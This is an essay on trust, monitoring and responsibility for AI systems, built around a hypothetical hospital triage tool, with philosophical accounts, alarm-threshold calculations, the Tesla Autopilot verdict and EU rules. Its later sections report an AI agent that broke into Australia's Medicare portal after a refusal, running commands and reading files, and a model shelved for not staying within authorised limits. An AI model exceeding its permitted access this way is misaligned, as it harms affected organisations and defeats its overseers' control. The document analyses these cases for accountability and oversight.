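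Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, think accounts like Baier's are too centred on human psychology. They argue that we can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and that finding out it has no good will would not settle the question. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and say that an AI system's obligations come from its functions.

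A system's design function is what its makers intended it to do, while its etiological function is the benefit that systems of its type have provided in the past and that helps explain why people still make them. In Simion and Kelp's example, a cancer-diagnosis system works as designed, but the design leaves it unable to recognise simple tumours. People still make such systems partly because they recognise tumours, so this one fails to fulfil its etiological function. Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological function takes priority when the two conflict, so a maker cannot call a bad product trustworthy just because it matches a bad design.

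This gives the hospital a useful way to criticise a supplier, but it depends on identifying the right benefit. Suppose hospitals keep buying triage software mainly because it lets them employ fewer nurses. Saving money would then help explain why the software exists, and a system that saved money while missing heart attacks would be fulfilling one of its functions. Simion and Kelp could answer that finding dangerous cases is also part of the explanation, or that patients' benefit matters more. But their account would then depend largely on a moral judgement about whose benefit counts, and less on the software's history.

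It is also unclear why having a function creates an obligation. A blunt knife fails to do what knives are for, but it has not breached a duty to anyone. If Simion and Kelp use "obligation" to mean only a standard that the system can meet or miss, Ryan can accept everything they say and call it reliability. If they mean something the system owes to patients, they need to explain how software can owe anything.

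The two sides therefore disagree less in practice than they seem to. Both want the system to do its job well, and neither thinks the system can apologise or compensate a family. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), a reply to Simion and Kelp, combines the two views by requiring reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. The hospital can adopt this approach without settling what "trustworthy" means. It would need both good software and managers who are honest about the software's mistakes, because neither makes up for the lack of the other.

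### Warranted trust

A nurse still needs to know when her confidence in the system is justified. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, approach this by asking what she is trusting the system to do. They call this the contract, though it need not be a legal document, and they insist on making it explicit. Their definitions are:

- A system is *trustworthy* with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
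- A person *trusts* the system with respect to that contract if she believes it is capable of keeping it and accepts vulnerability to what it does.
- Her trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing how well the system can keep the contract would change her trust.

"The system is good at triage" is too vague to be a contract. "Version 3 misses fewer than 5% of dangerous cases among this hospital's patients" is much better. But if the system does much worse with patients over 80, a nurse could accept that sentence as true and still be badly wrong about an elderly man. The contract has to specify the groups and conditions it covers.

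Jacovi and colleagues show that knowing where a model fails can matter more than its overall success rate. They imagine a model that is right only half the time, no better than chance, but is right more often about some kinds of case than others. Once users know which kinds, they can anticipate when to believe it, although its accuracy has not changed. A triage nurse could make good use of a mediocre system if she knew that it was dependable about chest pain and poor at everything else.

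Trust is unwarranted if it comes from the wrong source. Accurate models often come with attractive screens, because well-funded developers tend to produce both. But a nurse who trusts a system because of its screen would keep trusting it even if its accuracy fell sharply. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing for this by measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again.

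The hospital can use old records to test safely whether its nurses' trust depends on how good the system is. Suppose it gives them 200 past cases, half ranked by the current version and half by a deliberately worsened one, and tells them after each case what happened to the patient. If they accept 95% of the good version's rankings and 94% of the bad one's, their trust hardly depends on the system's quality. This may be because they can't see the mistakes from their desks, not because they are gullible. In that case, the hospital has to tell them when the system gets worse.

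Warranted trust may still be the wrong amount. A nurse could trust both versions too much and still trust the better one more. Appropriate trust also need not be warranted, as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out. For example, a nurse who trusts a system because of how it looks on screen may happen to be using a good one. The hospital should want trust that is both appropriate and warranted, because a nurse who is right by luck today will go on trusting the system after a bad update.

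Patients can't meet this standard directly, since most don't know the software exists. Jacovi and colleagues accept that people can gain warranted trust through experts who have examined the system. They add that deciding whether to trust the expert is a matter of trust between people. For patients, then, the question is whether the hospital deserves their trust.

### Trust where one has no control

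People seem to need trust only where control is missing. Baier calls trust an alternative to vigilance and the threat of sanctions, and Ryan quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's remark that trust is redundant when outcomes are guaranteed. But trusting a system that nobody controls also seems reckless. If trust is needed only where there is no control and justified only where there is some, it seems that trust can never be both needed and justified.

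The conflict disappears when one person trusts and another has the control. The patient in the waiting room needs trust because he can't change his place in the queue. His trust is reasonable partly because the head of the department can change it. Ryan's account suggests this answer, since he accepts that people can trust those who develop and use AI.

People can sometimes rely on something that nobody controls. Sailors rely on tide tables although nobody controls the tides, because the tides are regular and the tables have a long record of being right. Similarly, a hospital could reasonably rely on a well-tested program for a while even if nobody could modify it. But patients and software change in ways that tides do not, so somebody has to notice the changes and be able to act on them. A patient who trusts the hospital expects the hospital to make sure that somebody can.

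However, having control over a system doesn't make people trustworthy. A manager who can adjust the system within an hour can do so to protect patients from a new infection, or to reduce the number of cases it classes as urgent and so meet a waiting-time target. The more control a hospital has over the system, the more its patients depend on how its managers intend to use that control.

The hospital can write penalties into its contract with the provider. These work well for anything it can check, such as whether the provider announced an update, but less well for what it can't. If the provider left an embarrassing test out of its report, the managers may never find out, so they have to trust it not to. Baier argues that a husband who relies entirely on his wife's fear of punishment would be wise to leave her no discretion, because she could use it against him. A hospital that relies only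 on penalties should likewise demand the raw test data or arrange its own trial.

### Whether the institution deserves it

Ryan reports that philosophers disagree about what it means to trust an institution. Some think an organisation can itself have commitments to people, while others think trusting it means trusting its members. The difference matters when staff leave. A family who trusted a particular doctor to investigate a death has no reason to trust her successor, unless the hospital has made the investigation part of the job.

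A more serious difficulty is that emergency patients can't choose another hospital. They may have to act as if they trusted a hospital they have good reason to doubt. A full waiting room is therefore poor evidence that patients trust the hospital, and no evidence that it deserves their trust.

Baier's test for whether a trust relationship is morally decent is whether it could survive each side knowing what the other relies on to keep it going. A relationship fails the test if it depends on one person's threats or the other's concealment. She admits exceptions, such as trust in the police to do their job properly, which involves some fear. The test also covers only two parties at a time, which she regards as a defect.

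Suppose the managers know how badly the system does with patients over 80, and they expect no complaints because these patients don't know. The patients would probably stop trusting the managers if they learned this, so the relationship fails the test even if the system is better overall. If the managers instead announce the problem and let doctors rank these patients, they have nothing to hide. Some patients may trust them less after hearing about the problem, but the trust that remains does not depend on patients being unaware of it.

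The hospital may pass Baier's test with its patients even while the provider conceals a weakness from the hospital. The patients then trust honest people whose assurances are false. To examine the whole chain, somebody also has to apply the test to the relationships between the hospital and the provider and between the provider and the regulator. Trust in the hospital is reasonable only if the hospital has done more than repeat what the provider told it.

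### Reliability without an explanation

If the system has a good record, the hospital may not need to know how it reaches its rankings. The ethicist Alex London made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they still use lithium as a mood stabiliser without being sure of its mechanism. They were justified in using these treatments because they had evidence that they helped. London thinks that insisting on explainable software, even when it is less accurate, could harm patients.

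In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) provide a theory to support this. They doubt that explanations can do what people expect of them. If one program diagnoses skin cancer and a second purports to show the factors behind the diagnosis, the doctor needs a reason to believe that the second program is accurate. If that program is also opaque, she has the same problem with it that she had with the first.

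Their alternative is computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produces them. They take four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Developers have compared the system's results with known solutions and experimental data.
- They have checked whether the results reflect real features of the problem or are artefacts of the model.
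- The system and the methods behind it have a record of successes and failures.
- Experts have judged and approved it.

These indicators are sensible, but Durán and Jongsma's formal definition is very little help in deciding how much reliability is enough. It compares the chance of trustworthy results from a reliable system with the chance from an unreliable one that has been lucky so far, and the reliable system naturally does better. A hospital can't use this comparison to decide whether to accept 50 missed cases or five, so it still needs a standard and a test of the kind a safety case contains.

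A good record can also hide the fact that a system succeeds for a bad reason. Dina Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, imagines someone using a program that distinguishes dogs from wolves to decide whether to adopt an animal. Its makers advertise a high success rate. But every wolf in the training pictures stood in snow, and the program identifies wolves by the snow, so it could easily call a wolf on a lawn a dog.

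A triage system could have the same flaw. It might learn to rate patients as in danger when a nurse has already ordered a heart tracing. This would work very well on past records, because experienced nurses order tracings for patients who worry them. Once the system is in use, nurses may wait for its ranking before ordering one, and the clue will disappear. Even a large test on old cases would not reveal this, because the nurses in those cases had no ranking to wait for.

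Durán and Jongsma can reply that checking for artefacts is one of their indicators. That is a good answer, but the check requires learning something about what the system responds to. They also say that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, yet later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a system is reliable. A partial explanation that helps engineers find the snow is valuable even if it would not satisfy someone who wanted to follow every step.

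The comparison with aspirin has a related weakness. A tablet is much the same in every hospital, so evidence about a drug usually lasts longer than evidence about software. London's argument is strongest for a fixed version of a system used in the conditions in which it was tested.

Durán and Jongsma also accept that a doctor who is justified in believing a result may not be justified in acting on it. They give the example of an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once as a precaution, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could believe the prediction and still disagree about what to do, so someone has to weigh the risks for each baby. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply that some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments are compelling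 but that there are still reasons for fear.

Whether someone needs an explanation depends on what they would do with it. Simion and Kelp think someone refused a mortgage needs to know why so they can improve their credit score, while a patient may gain little from an account of how a complicated diagnostic system works. In triage, a patient mainly needs to know that they can ask to be reassessed if they feel worse. The engineers need to know what the system responds to, and the nurses need to know when it tends to fail. A hospital can manage without a full explanation of each ranking, but it would be unwise to go without this information.

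### What changes people's trust

People's trust often depends on things other than evidence of reliability. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to predict students' scores on a mathematics test and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32% chose it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did. In a second study, people were about as likely to choose the model when they could adjust its predictions by only two percentiles as when they could adjust them by ten.

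The participants did better as a result, because more of them used a model that predicted better than they did. But the model was the same in every group, so its reliability can't explain why more people chose it. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, the extra trust was unwarranted, although it was appropriate in this case. A supplier could use the same method to sell a bad system. Nurses who are allowed to move each patient up or down one place in a queue may accept the software more readily, even though they can do almost nothing for a patient it has wrongly put at the back.

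More trust can also make people worse at their part of the job. Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), in *Introduction matters*, put 40 people in a driving simulator for 17 minutes with an automated car that sometimes needed them to take over. Half had read an introduction designed to increase their trust, and half had read one designed to lower it. The group with the more trusting introduction looked at the road less. When an obstacle forced them to take over, they took 1.15 seconds longer on average than the other group, and six of them hit it, compared with none in the other group.

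This was a small simulator experiment, but because only the introduction differed, it is fairly good evidence that what people hear about a system can affect safety. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* summarises a study that similarly found that people who trusted an autonomous car more were less likely to stay aware enough of their surroundings to take back control. Participants generally accepted that they were responsible, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take over. This study measured what people said they would do, so it is weaker evidence about how they would drive. Together, the two studies give the hospital a reason to introduce its system by telling nurses where it fails rather than how clever it is.

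Surveys measure trust in AI more generally. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Two-thirds used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Willingness was higher in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%). The gap between use and trust fits Baier's observation that we can rely without trusting. We can't judge from the survey whether 46% is too high or too low, because "AI" includes both a spelling checker and a system that decides who sees a doctor. Jacovi and colleagues would add that people are not vulnerable to anything when they answer a questionnaire, so their answers may not predict what they would do in an emergency department.

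In a 2023 survey of about 2,000 American adults, 66% had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 58% had little trust in it to make sure that an AI tool would not harm them (Nong and Platt, *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). People who trusted their health system more in general were also more likely to trust it with AI, so patients seem to judge the institution as well as the technology. However, a hospital with a better safety record can't assume that its patients know about it.

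The hospital should try to deserve its patients' trust and give them a fair chance to find out whether it does. It should not aim to raise these figures, because a campaign could make patients more trusting without making them safer.

### Matching trust to proof

Before the system goes into use, the managers can work through every relationship in which someone depends on someone else:

1. Write down what each person is depending on, as a claim that could turn out to be false.
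2. Record who would be harmed if it were false, and whether they had any choice.
3. Decide what evidence would support the claim, and get it from someone other than the party making the claim wherever possible.
4. Limit the dependence to the patients, conditions and software version that the evidence covers.
5. Tell the people who depend on the claim what would make it unsafe to go on doing so, and make sure the news will reach them.

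For the hypothetical hospital, the result might look like this:

| Who depends on whom | For what | On what proof | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses rely on the system | Ranking patients under 80 in ordinary conditions | A trial on the hospital's own patients, with known weaknesses listed | A new version, missing data or an unfamiliar illness |
| Managers trust the provider | Complete test results and warning of changes | The raw results, the hospital's own trial and the provider's past conduct | The provider withholds a result or changes the software without notice |
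| Nurses trust the managers | Acting on reports of bad rankings, and not using staff as scapegoats | What happened after earlier reports | Managers ignore reports or punish people for making them |
| Patients trust the hospital | Using the system for their benefit and admitting its faults | Published results for each group, outside inspection, and a person who will answer questions | The hospital conceals a weakness or nobody will answer |

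The table uses "rely" for the software and "trust" for people because each calls for different evidence. A trial can show how often the system misses a dangerous case, but to judge whether a manager will tell the truth about the next one, the nurses have to look at how she has treated them before.

Suppose an 84-year-old man arrives at 3 a.m. and the system ranks him as safe to wait. The trial does not support relying on that ranking, however well the system has done with younger patients, so a doctor should rank him. For a 40-year-old with the same symptoms, the nurse may rely on the ranking but should still act on anything alarming she sees. If the provider installed a new version the evening before, the trial no longer supports relying on the ranking for the 40-year-old either.

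The patients' row is the hardest to satisfy, because the man on the stretcher can't study published results. Other people must already have studied them, including some who don't work for the hospital and would have reported bad results. A notice in the waiting room can say that software helps decide the order in which patients are seen and that he should call a nurse if he feels worse, but it should not ask him to trust the software. If the hospital can't get adequate proof for one of these relationships, it should narrow what the system does until nobody has to depend on the missing proof, for example by letting it move patients forward in the queue but never back.

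## Checking the system in use and responding to harm

Once patients depend on the triage system, Goodin's second and third requirements apply. The hospital must check from time to time that the system still works as expected, and must alter or replace it when it no longer seems likely to get dangerous cases to a doctor in time. "From time to time" is vague, but the hypothetical hospital can work out how much it would learn from a monthly check.

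### An alarm at nine misses

The hospital sees 1,000 dangerous cases a year, or about 83 a month. If the system misses 5% of them, the managers should expect about 4.2 misses a month, with more in some months by chance. They need a threshold for starting an investigation. Suppose they choose nine misses in a month.

If one miss makes another no more likely, the chance of exactly *k* misses in a month when *m* are expected is roughly:

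P(*k*) = *m*ᵏ e⁻ᵐ ÷ *k*!

With *m* at 4.2, the chance of nine or more misses in a month is about 3%, so a system that still misses 5% would set off a false alarm about once in three years. If the miss rate doubles to 10%, the system will miss an average of 8.3 patients a month, and the chance of nine or more misses rises to about 45%. On average, the alarm will then take a little over two months to go off, by which time the system will have missed about nine more patients than it would have at the old rate.

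The managers could choose a different alarm:

| Alarm | Chance of a false alarm at a 5% miss rate | Chance of catching a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or more misses in a month | 13% | 73% |
| Nine or more misses in a month | 3% | 45% |
| Twenty or more misses in three months | 3% | 87% |

A monthly alarm set at seven would go off for no reason about once every eight months, and staff might learn to ignore it. The three-month total is much better for telling a good system from a bad one, but a hospital that relied on it alone could take a whole quarter to learn of a sudden failure. Using the monthly and quarterly alarms together would be sensible.

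### Misses that come to light late

These figures assume that the hospital knows about every miss by the end of each month. Some missed patients collapse in the waiting room, where staff notice. Others go home and come back a week later, or go to a different hospital.

If the managers hear of only half the misses before the monthly count, a system that misses 10% produces about 4.2 known misses, the same as a fully reported system that misses 5%. The alarm at nine misses then catches the doubled rate in only 3% of months. Lowering the alarm to six raises this to about 24%, with a false alarm in about 2% of months. Waiting for the complete figures restores the original odds, but if the rate has doubled, each month of waiting means about four more missed patients.

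The hospital can shorten the delay by phoning a random sample of patients two days after they go home, and by asking neighbouring hospitals to tell it when they see a patient it recently sent away. It can also watch figures that are available the same day, such as the share of patients ranked as urgent, the number of blank fields and how often nurses overrule the system. These figures don't count misses, but if the share of urgent patients drops by a third on the morning after an update, managers should investigate before anyone is harmed. They should also be suspicious of several months without a known miss, because the most likely explanation is that people have stopped reporting them.

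### Restricting, pausing and withdrawing

When the alarm goes off, the managers have to decide how to rank patients during the investigation. Switching the system off can be the wrong choice even if it has exceeded its limit. Suppose its miss rate has risen to 7%. Doctors alone miss 10%, so a pause would raise the expected number of misses from about 5.8 a month to 8.3. If the system's miss rate were also 10%, a pause would make no difference on average. If an update caused the rise, restoring the previous version would do more good than either pausing the system or leaving it running.

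Restricting the system's use makes sense when managers know which patients the fault affects, for example those over 80. They should pause the system when they cannot tell whom the fault affects or whether it is getting worse, provided enough doctors are available to take over. A hospital that has cut its staff because the software saved work may no longer have this option. Managers should withdraw the system when nobody can repair the fault, or when the provider will not say what caused it.

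Some failures justify pausing the system after a single case. If the system ranks an unconscious patient as safe to wait, something in the safety case is false, and the managers do not need more examples before they act. Before the system goes into use, they should list the failures that would trigger a pause and name the person who will order it. Otherwise the decision may fall to the manager who bought the system, who has reasons to hope the alarm is false.

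Stopping a system is easiest before anyone depends on it. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. By this account, OpenAI met Goodin's third requirement early enough that no customer had to change anything. Outsiders cannot tell from press reports whether the company applied a limit it had fixed in advance or decided after seeing the results. If it decided after seeing them, commercial pressure could easily lead it to decide differently next time.

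### Four jobs after a death

Suppose that, despite the checks, a man whom the system ranked as safe dies in the waiting room. Somebody has to find the cause, answer to his family, compensate them, and blame anyone who deserves it. These are separate tasks. Ulgen, in *A 'Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach' to Legal Responsibility for AI*, makes a similar point about legal sanctions, which can punish the person responsible, repair the victim's loss or prevent a repetition. A fine does not compensate the family, for example, and compensating them does not fix the software.

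Finding the cause depends on records made before the death. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can assign responsibility for harm by AI agents without records kept throughout the agents' use. They define a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if that party's decisions were removed. They then ask whether a reasonably informed party in that role would have foreseen the harm, so that a company cannot excuse itself by keeping poor documentation. The parties' shares of responsibility, plus a remainder assigned to institutions such as regulators, must add up to one.

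Hu and colleagues accept that nobody can observe causal contributions directly and propose estimating them, for instance by replaying events with one element changed. But their definition goes wrong when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the outcome. Suppose the provider's update misreads blood pressure and the hospital's new form puts it in the wrong field. If either fault were removed, the other would still have sent the man to the waiting room, so each party's contribution comes out as zero.

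Kiener discusses such cases, using the example of two assassins who shoot the same victim at the same moment, and concludes that both are fully responsible. Shares that add up to one suit compensation, because the family should recover its loss only once, but not explanations, since the provider would still have to explain the whole of its own mistake. The hospital can follow the practical advice without the formula. It should store the information the system received, the version that ranked the patient, the ranking, and what the nurse did with it.

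### Answering without fault

The family should not have to wait for an inquiry before anyone speaks to them. On Kiener's account of strict answerability, the hospital owes them an answer even if nobody was at fault. Despite the similar name, this differs from strict liability in law, which applies even to someone who proves they took due care. Someone who is strictly answerable can avoid blame by showing that they took due care, but they still owe a reply.

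To answer in this sense, the hospital has to say why it used the system, what it did to guard against missed cases, and what part it played in this one. That is more than the report of events an eyewitness could give. The hospital might offer a justification or an excuse. Baum and colleagues add that it might argue that the harm lay outside its role, or that the system did not cause it. If none of these replies is true, it should acknowledge its part and apologise. The family still has a right to ask, even if the software is too complicated for anyone to reconstruct the ranking.

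Shoemaker thinks that a blameless lorry driver has nothing to answer for. He objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and that nobody has this opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. According to Baum and colleagues, Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The driver could not have reacted to the child in time, but he had earlier opportunities to take precautions against accidents, and those precautions were a response to the same reasons.

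This works well for a hospital that spent months deciding how to test and supervise its system, but it depends on how broadly one describes the type of harm. Everybody in medicine has had some opportunity to guard against "missed illness", so under that description the first doctor to see a new disease would be answerable for missing it. Kiener might accept this, because the doctor would owe only a brief answer. But the more broadly he describes the harm, the less a person's answerability depends on any precaution they could have taken.

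Kiener also excludes people whose mistakes would have caused the harm if something else hadn't. In one of his examples, a driver's settings make a car speed up and crash. If they hadn't, a fault in the engineer's backup system would have made it speed up anyway. In Kiener's view, only the driver has to answer for the crash. That may be right about who must answer to the victims, but investigators should examine the backup as closely as the settings, because its fault could still kill someone.

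### Whether blame suppresses learning

People who expect punishment for a mistake have a reason to hide it, and nobody can correct a mistake they don't know about. Aviation has built its investigations around this idea. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. A pilot can therefore help investigators understand a crash without the board's report being used in such a lawsuit, though police and courts can still hold their own proceedings.

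Denmark offers some evidence that protection increases reporting. In 2001 it passed a law that made reports of aviation incidents confidential and protected people who reported them from punishment. *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Nørbjerg, 2003) describes a rise from about 15 reports a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the rise can't be credited to protection alone, and more reports help passengers only if somebody acts on them.

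In hospitals, a rising number of reports can be a good sign. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected the better-led teams to make fewer errors, but they had higher recorded error rates. She concluded that their members were probably more willing to talk about mistakes. Eight units are too few to confirm this, but a manager who compared the units by their recorded errors could have punished the one that was most open about them.

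Many hospitals have since adopted a "just culture", supporting staff who make honest mistakes, correcting those who drift into risky habits, and disciplining only those who are reckless. There is little evidence that this makes patients safer. *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals* (Edwards, 2018) found that most of the hospitals surveyed said they had adopted the approach, but it found little sign of an effect on measured safety. This may be because announcing a just culture is much easier than persuading nurses to believe in it. *Restorative Just Culture* (Kaur and colleagues, 2019) estimated that one English health trust saved about £2.5 million after it changed how it treated staff involved in incidents. The study had no comparison group, and savings on disciplinary cases do not show that patients came to less harm.

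Van de Poel and Sand discuss the same conflict in an earlier paper, *Varieties of Responsibility*. They accept that holding innovators responsible for a product's failures can make them less willing to learn about those failures. But they argue that the different kinds of responsibility serve different purposes, which need not conflict, and they make accountability central to responsible innovation. Requiring people to account for a failure produces information that they have a motive to withhold when they expect blame.

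The evidence therefore supports only the narrow claim that people report fewer honest mistakes if reporting gets them punished. It doesn't justify sparing a manager who ignored the reports, and blaming people for concealment should make learning easier. The hospital could promise not to discipline anyone for a mistake they report promptly, unless they were reckless. It could also have different people investigate causes and handle discipline. The family should still receive the findings, though they may have to accept not knowing which nurse first raised the alarm.

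### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research spending on medicines as part of an internal test of its abilities. The most detailed account, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), draws on emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from another health agency and turned to Medicare's statistics portal, which the agency Services Australia runs. There it ran commands on the server without a password, read internal files and created a small file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

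OpenAI had a duty to control an agent that it had connected to other people's computers. The agent should clearly have stopped or asked a human after the first website's refusal. OpenAI's monitoring also failed. The company discovered the break-in on 11 August, almost eight weeks later, when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs.

It then waited another month. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, it emailed a public inbox that Services Australia keeps for tips about security weaknesses. Staff found the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia also had duties. It ran a portal that an outsider could enter without a password. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted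 investigators to find out why the government had not detected the intrusion itself. Two years earlier, auditors had rated the agency's arrangements for managing such incidents as only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

OpenAI apologised in late September and announced an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the incident should not have happened. According to *OpenAI przeprasza*, by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, he said staff had treated it as a technical problem and looked for technical counterparts to tell, which he called inadequate. OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests, and an alarm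 goes off if one uses the internet in a forbidden way. It has also decided to notify those affected before it fully understands what happened. Kwon said these changes had allowed it to tell the government of New South Wales within 48 hours about another break-in, which they had evidently not prevented.

Nobody at OpenAI chose to enter the portal, but this does not seem to leave a responsibility gap, because the company had released an agent with reduced safeguards onto the open internet without watching it. Kwon's apology conceded much of the fault. Legal consequences have been slight. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says that the agent broke no current law, but the lack of an investigation does not establish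 that. Albanese described the direct effects as minor, but a company can be to blame for leaving a dangerous system uncontrolled even if little harm results.

In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a safety regulator and a possible new offence. The offence would apply if a company's model engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. It would punish a failure of prospective responsibility, but only after the model had done something harmful. None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published recommendations create no duty to report and set no start date, and the government plans to introduce its bill in 2027.

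Meanwhile, AI companies can decide whether to report. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to parliament and said they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, much as Denmark protected its air traffic controllers. OpenAI's later behaviour suggests that public blame can speed up reporting, but OpenAI is famous and was in the middle of a parliamentary inquiry. A less visible company might decide it is safer not to search its old records, and a duty to report would not prevent that unless the law also required companies to search.

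### Benavides v. Tesla

The Australian case involved a serious failure but little harm. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a woman died, and a court had to divide responsibility between a driver and the company whose software he was using.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it while his foot was on the accelerator. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

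Her family and Angulo sued Tesla for defective design and inadequate warnings. Tesla replied that McGee had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator, and that the driver was always responsible for the car. McGee admitted fault but testified that he had trusted the technology too much. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to make sure they paid attention. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that carmakers, including Tesla, restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Such a restriction is one way to close a control gap, and it doesn't depend on the driver staying alert.

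On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It valued the claimants' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. McGee had already settled with the claimants. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal, so the amounts may still change.

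The $43 million is compensation, while the $200 million is meant to express blame and to deter. McGee was plainly at fault, and in many crashes of this kind the driver would have taken all the blame, becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Here the jury did not let his fault excuse the company for a danger it could have reduced years earlier. It is less clear whether a restriction on Autopilot would have saved Benavides Leon, since McGee might have reached for his phone in an ordinary car too. The jury had to decide what was more likely than not, and another jury might have decided differently.

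The claimants also had trouble finding out what had happened. The car had sent Tesla a record of the crash within minutes, but the claimants' lawyers got the data only after their own expert recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding the data deliberately. A family with less money or less persistent lawyers might never have seen it.

### Reporting and compensation in the European Union

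Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is ten days for a death and two for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first, so an unfinished investigation does not excuse a late report. The provider must also inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later search for causes. A hospital that needs an urgent repair should therefore ask the provider to keep an unaltered copy of the faulty version.

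Deployers must tell the provider about serious incidents immediately and suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed poses a risk of serious harm. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, these do not apply yet. If the triage software counts as a medical device, its provider will report deaths mostly under the separate rules for devices.

The Act's definition leaves out near misses. If the system ranks a dying woman as safe and a nurse happens to notice her, the hospital has no serious incident to report. It should record these cases anyway, because they are more common than deaths and reveal the same faults. The Medicare break-in would probably fall outside Article 73 as well, since it injured nobody and a research agent is not obviously a high-risk system. A separate provision requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report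 serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Australian review's proposals are broader, because they cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents.

Compensation will depend largely on the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A dead patient's family will have to prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused the death. They will not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault, so the manufacturer can be liable without being to blame, like the customer who breaks a vase.

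Proving a defect in software is difficult for a family, so the directive makes it easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the family has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. In most countries, it can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. But it cannot argue that the system was sound when sold if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

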